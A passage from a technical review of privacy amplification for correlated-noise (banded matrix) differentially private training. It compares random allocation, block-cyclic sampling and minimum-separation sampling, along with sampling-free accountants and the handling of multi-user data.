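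The simulation also shows how σ responds to small changes in C, which made it possible to optimise C with amplification taken into account. This reduced the error by up to about 10%. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) instead uses matrices that come from explicit formulas. In a test with eight passes and 2,048 steps, these had a lower error under strict guarantees than a banded matrix optimised specifically for random allocation.

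On CIFAR-10, random allocation with banded noise was as accurate as block-cyclic sampling at small ε and up to one percentage point more accurate at larger ε. Most of these runs again shuffled the data instead of using random allocation. One further experiment used random allocation, padding or truncating every batch to exactly 500 examples, and its model was still much more accurate than one trained with correlated noise and no amplification. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assumed that truncation does not affect privacy, but the privacy accounting needs a correction for it.

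### Accounting without simulation

The number of draws grows in proportion to 1/δ, so verifying δ = 10⁻⁸ takes 100,000 times as many as verifying δ = 10⁻³. Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026), in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation*, also object that the result either holds only with high probability or requires a program that sometimes does not train the model. They developed two accountants for the same repeated form of random allocation, neither of which needs random draws.

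One accountant calculates Rényi divergences. At a whole-number order α, this requires summing one term for every sequence of α patterns chosen from the b patterns, with repeats allowed. For α = 10 and b = 100, there are 10²⁰ terms. Schuchardt and Kalinin prove that an efficient shortcut for general matrices is unlikely to exist. If C has few bands, however, only patterns at nearby steps overlap, and a dynamic program can process the steps one after another. Its running time is proportional to bw·α^(2w), which is manageable for about four bands. For other matrices, the accountant calculates the overlap exactly within a narrow band and uses an upper limit for the rest, so the privacy bound is still valid but looser.

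The other accountant is a new version of conditional composition. It sets aside rare outputs that would reveal too much about the target's pattern and adds their probability to δ. For the remaining outputs, it bounds how confident the observer can be about the pattern at each step, so standard accounting can then combine the steps.

The Rényi accountant came close to the Monte Carlo values when ε was above roughly 2 to 4. Conditional composition gave tighter bounds than the Rényi accountant for ε up to 1, especially with many steps per pass. With four bands, 1,000 steps and 100 steps per pass, both accounting methods were faster than Monte Carlo simulation once δ was below 10⁻⁵. At 10,000 steps, conditional composition can take longer than simulation for the first σ, but it can reuse most of that computation for other values.

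### Sampling with a minimum separation

Block-cyclic sampling excludes every example that training *could* have used in the last w − 1 steps, although it used only a few of them. In *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, Dong and Ganesh (2026) exclude only the examples that training did use. At each step, every example that was absent from the last s − 1 batches enters the new batch independently with probability q. To keep the average batch size at B, the trainer sets

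q = p/(1 − p(s − 1)), with p = B/N.

In the worked example with s = 10, about 91,000 of the 100,000 examples are available at any step, so the sampling probability q is about 0.011. Block-cyclic sampling has only 10,000 available, so its sampling probability must be 0.1. If all examples are available at the start, the first batches are too large. The program can avoid this by giving each example a random imaginary history before step 1.

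With s = 1, the method is ordinary Poisson sampling. With s = b and q = 1, it is random allocation with the same batches in every pass, if the program uses the imaginary histories.

An example now has an enormous number of possible participation patterns, so the accountant can't add up their likelihoods one by one. But if C has at most s bands, each use of an example affects outputs that no other use affects. Let fₜ be the likelihood ratio between P and Q for the outputs from step t onwards, given that the example is available at step t. Then

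fₜ = (1 − q)·fₜ₊₁ + q·Rₜ·fₜ₊ₛ,

where Rₜ is the likelihood ratio for the s outputs starting at step t if training uses the example at that step. The first term covers the case in which the sampler skips the example, which is then available at the next step. The second covers a use, after which the example is unavailable until step t + s. The program sets f to 1 beyond the last step and works backwards to f₁, the ratio for the whole run. Monte Carlo accounting then proceeds as before.

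The number of times training uses an example varies less under the new scheme than under block-cyclic sampling, which reduces the privacy loss at high ε. In the worked example, the variance is about 8.2 instead of 9. At low ε, the two schemes' guarantees converge if the assignment to blocks is also random.

Dong and Ganesh compared expected errors over 1,024 steps with at most 32 bands. Minimum-separation sampling was never worse than random allocation. It was usually better over several passes and practically equal for a single pass. Block-cyclic sampling did better only when both ε and the number of steps per pass were small. They attribute this exception to the safety margin that Monte Carlo verification adds to σ, because the exception disappeared when they assumed perfect estimates.

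They also trained image classifiers on CINIC-10, an extension of CIFAR-10, for 1,500 steps, using each example five times on average. Minimum-separation sampling was up to two percentage points more accurate than block-cyclic sampling and up to four points more accurate than random allocation. At ε = 4, random allocation was slightly ahead, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

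In a production system with 14.7 million examples, 7,200 steps and 256 bands, the new sampler reduced σ from 0.627 to 0.47 at ε = 10. It needs a sampling probability of about 0.000125 in this setting, compared with about 0.031 for block-cyclic sampling. Testing each candidate σ took 7.5 billion simulated runs and 300 processor-days, which Dong and Ganesh consider little computation compared with preparing the data and training the model. They reported no accuracy figures because the application is confidential.

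The verification procedure also avoids the risk of ending up without a model. It tests several noise levels, and the guarantee for the highest level needs no simulation. Training uses the lowest level for which that level and all higher ones pass.

### Examples that belong to several users

A group email or a paper with several authors contains data about more than one person, so a program can't simply group the examples by person before sampling.

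Block-cyclic sampling would need to divide the users into w groups and discard every example shared by users in different groups. If every pair of users shares one example, only about 1/w of the data remains. Monte Carlo accounting for random allocation doesn't scale either, because a user's m examples can be allocated in bᵐ ways.

Dong and Ganesh adapt minimum-separation sampling by first limiting each user to m examples. At every step, the sampler draws each example with probability q, then drops it if any example that shares a user with it was drawn in the previous s − 1 steps. So after one of a user's examples enters a batch, all of that user's examples are absent for at least s − 1 steps. The only change to the dynamic program is that it adds up the cases in which a step uses from one to m of the user's examples.

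The rule counts earlier draws even if the sampler dropped those examples. Counting only examples that entered a batch would waste less data, but it would break the proof, because another person's example could then block one of the user's early uses and so allow more uses later. Dong and Ganesh conjecture that the same guarantee still holds.

They tested the method by fine-tuning a small language model on abstracts of multi-author scientific papers, with at most two examples per author. DP-SGD did best at ε = 1, but the test there left out the one-band version of the new method, which is equivalent to DP-SGD. From ε = 2 upwards, minimum-separation sampling with correlated noise had a lower test loss than DP-SGD or correlated noise without amplification. The unamplified version failed to train at ε = 1 and ε = 2.

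### What a fixed-order pipeline can use

If the loader has to read every example in stored order on every pass, none of these sampling methods applies. Correlated noise still works, but its privacy guarantee has to come from the participation pattern alone. If C has no negative entries, the trainer adds up C's columns at the steps that use an example, takes the length of the longest such sum over all examples, and divides it by σ to get μ. With independent noise, this gives √k/σ again.

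A pipeline that can shuffle its data once can use repeated random allocation. As Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe, the program draws the random batch sizes once and reads the shuffled data in the same order and with the same batch boundaries in every pass. The order must stay secret. The trainer can calculate ε with either Monte Carlo accounting or Schuchardt and Kalinin's method.

A loader that reads data sequentially can do block-cyclic sampling if it may skip examples. In the worked example with ten blocks, it could read all 10,000 examples of a block at each step and keep each one with probability 0.1, so it would read ten times as much data as training uses. With 50 blocks, it would read only twice as much as training uses, but the sampling probability would rise to 0.5, which gives little amplification.

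Minimum-separation sampling draws from almost the whole dataset at every step, so it doesn't suit a loader that can only read the original file in order. A program could instead prepare all the batches in advance, as it could for ordinary Poisson sampling, but it would add s − 1 steps to each randomly drawn gap between uses of the same example.

Phones that only wait s steps before rejoining still get no amplification. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give a realistic case in which a training step needs 6,500 phones and only 6,500 are available, so the server has to use all of them or wait for more.
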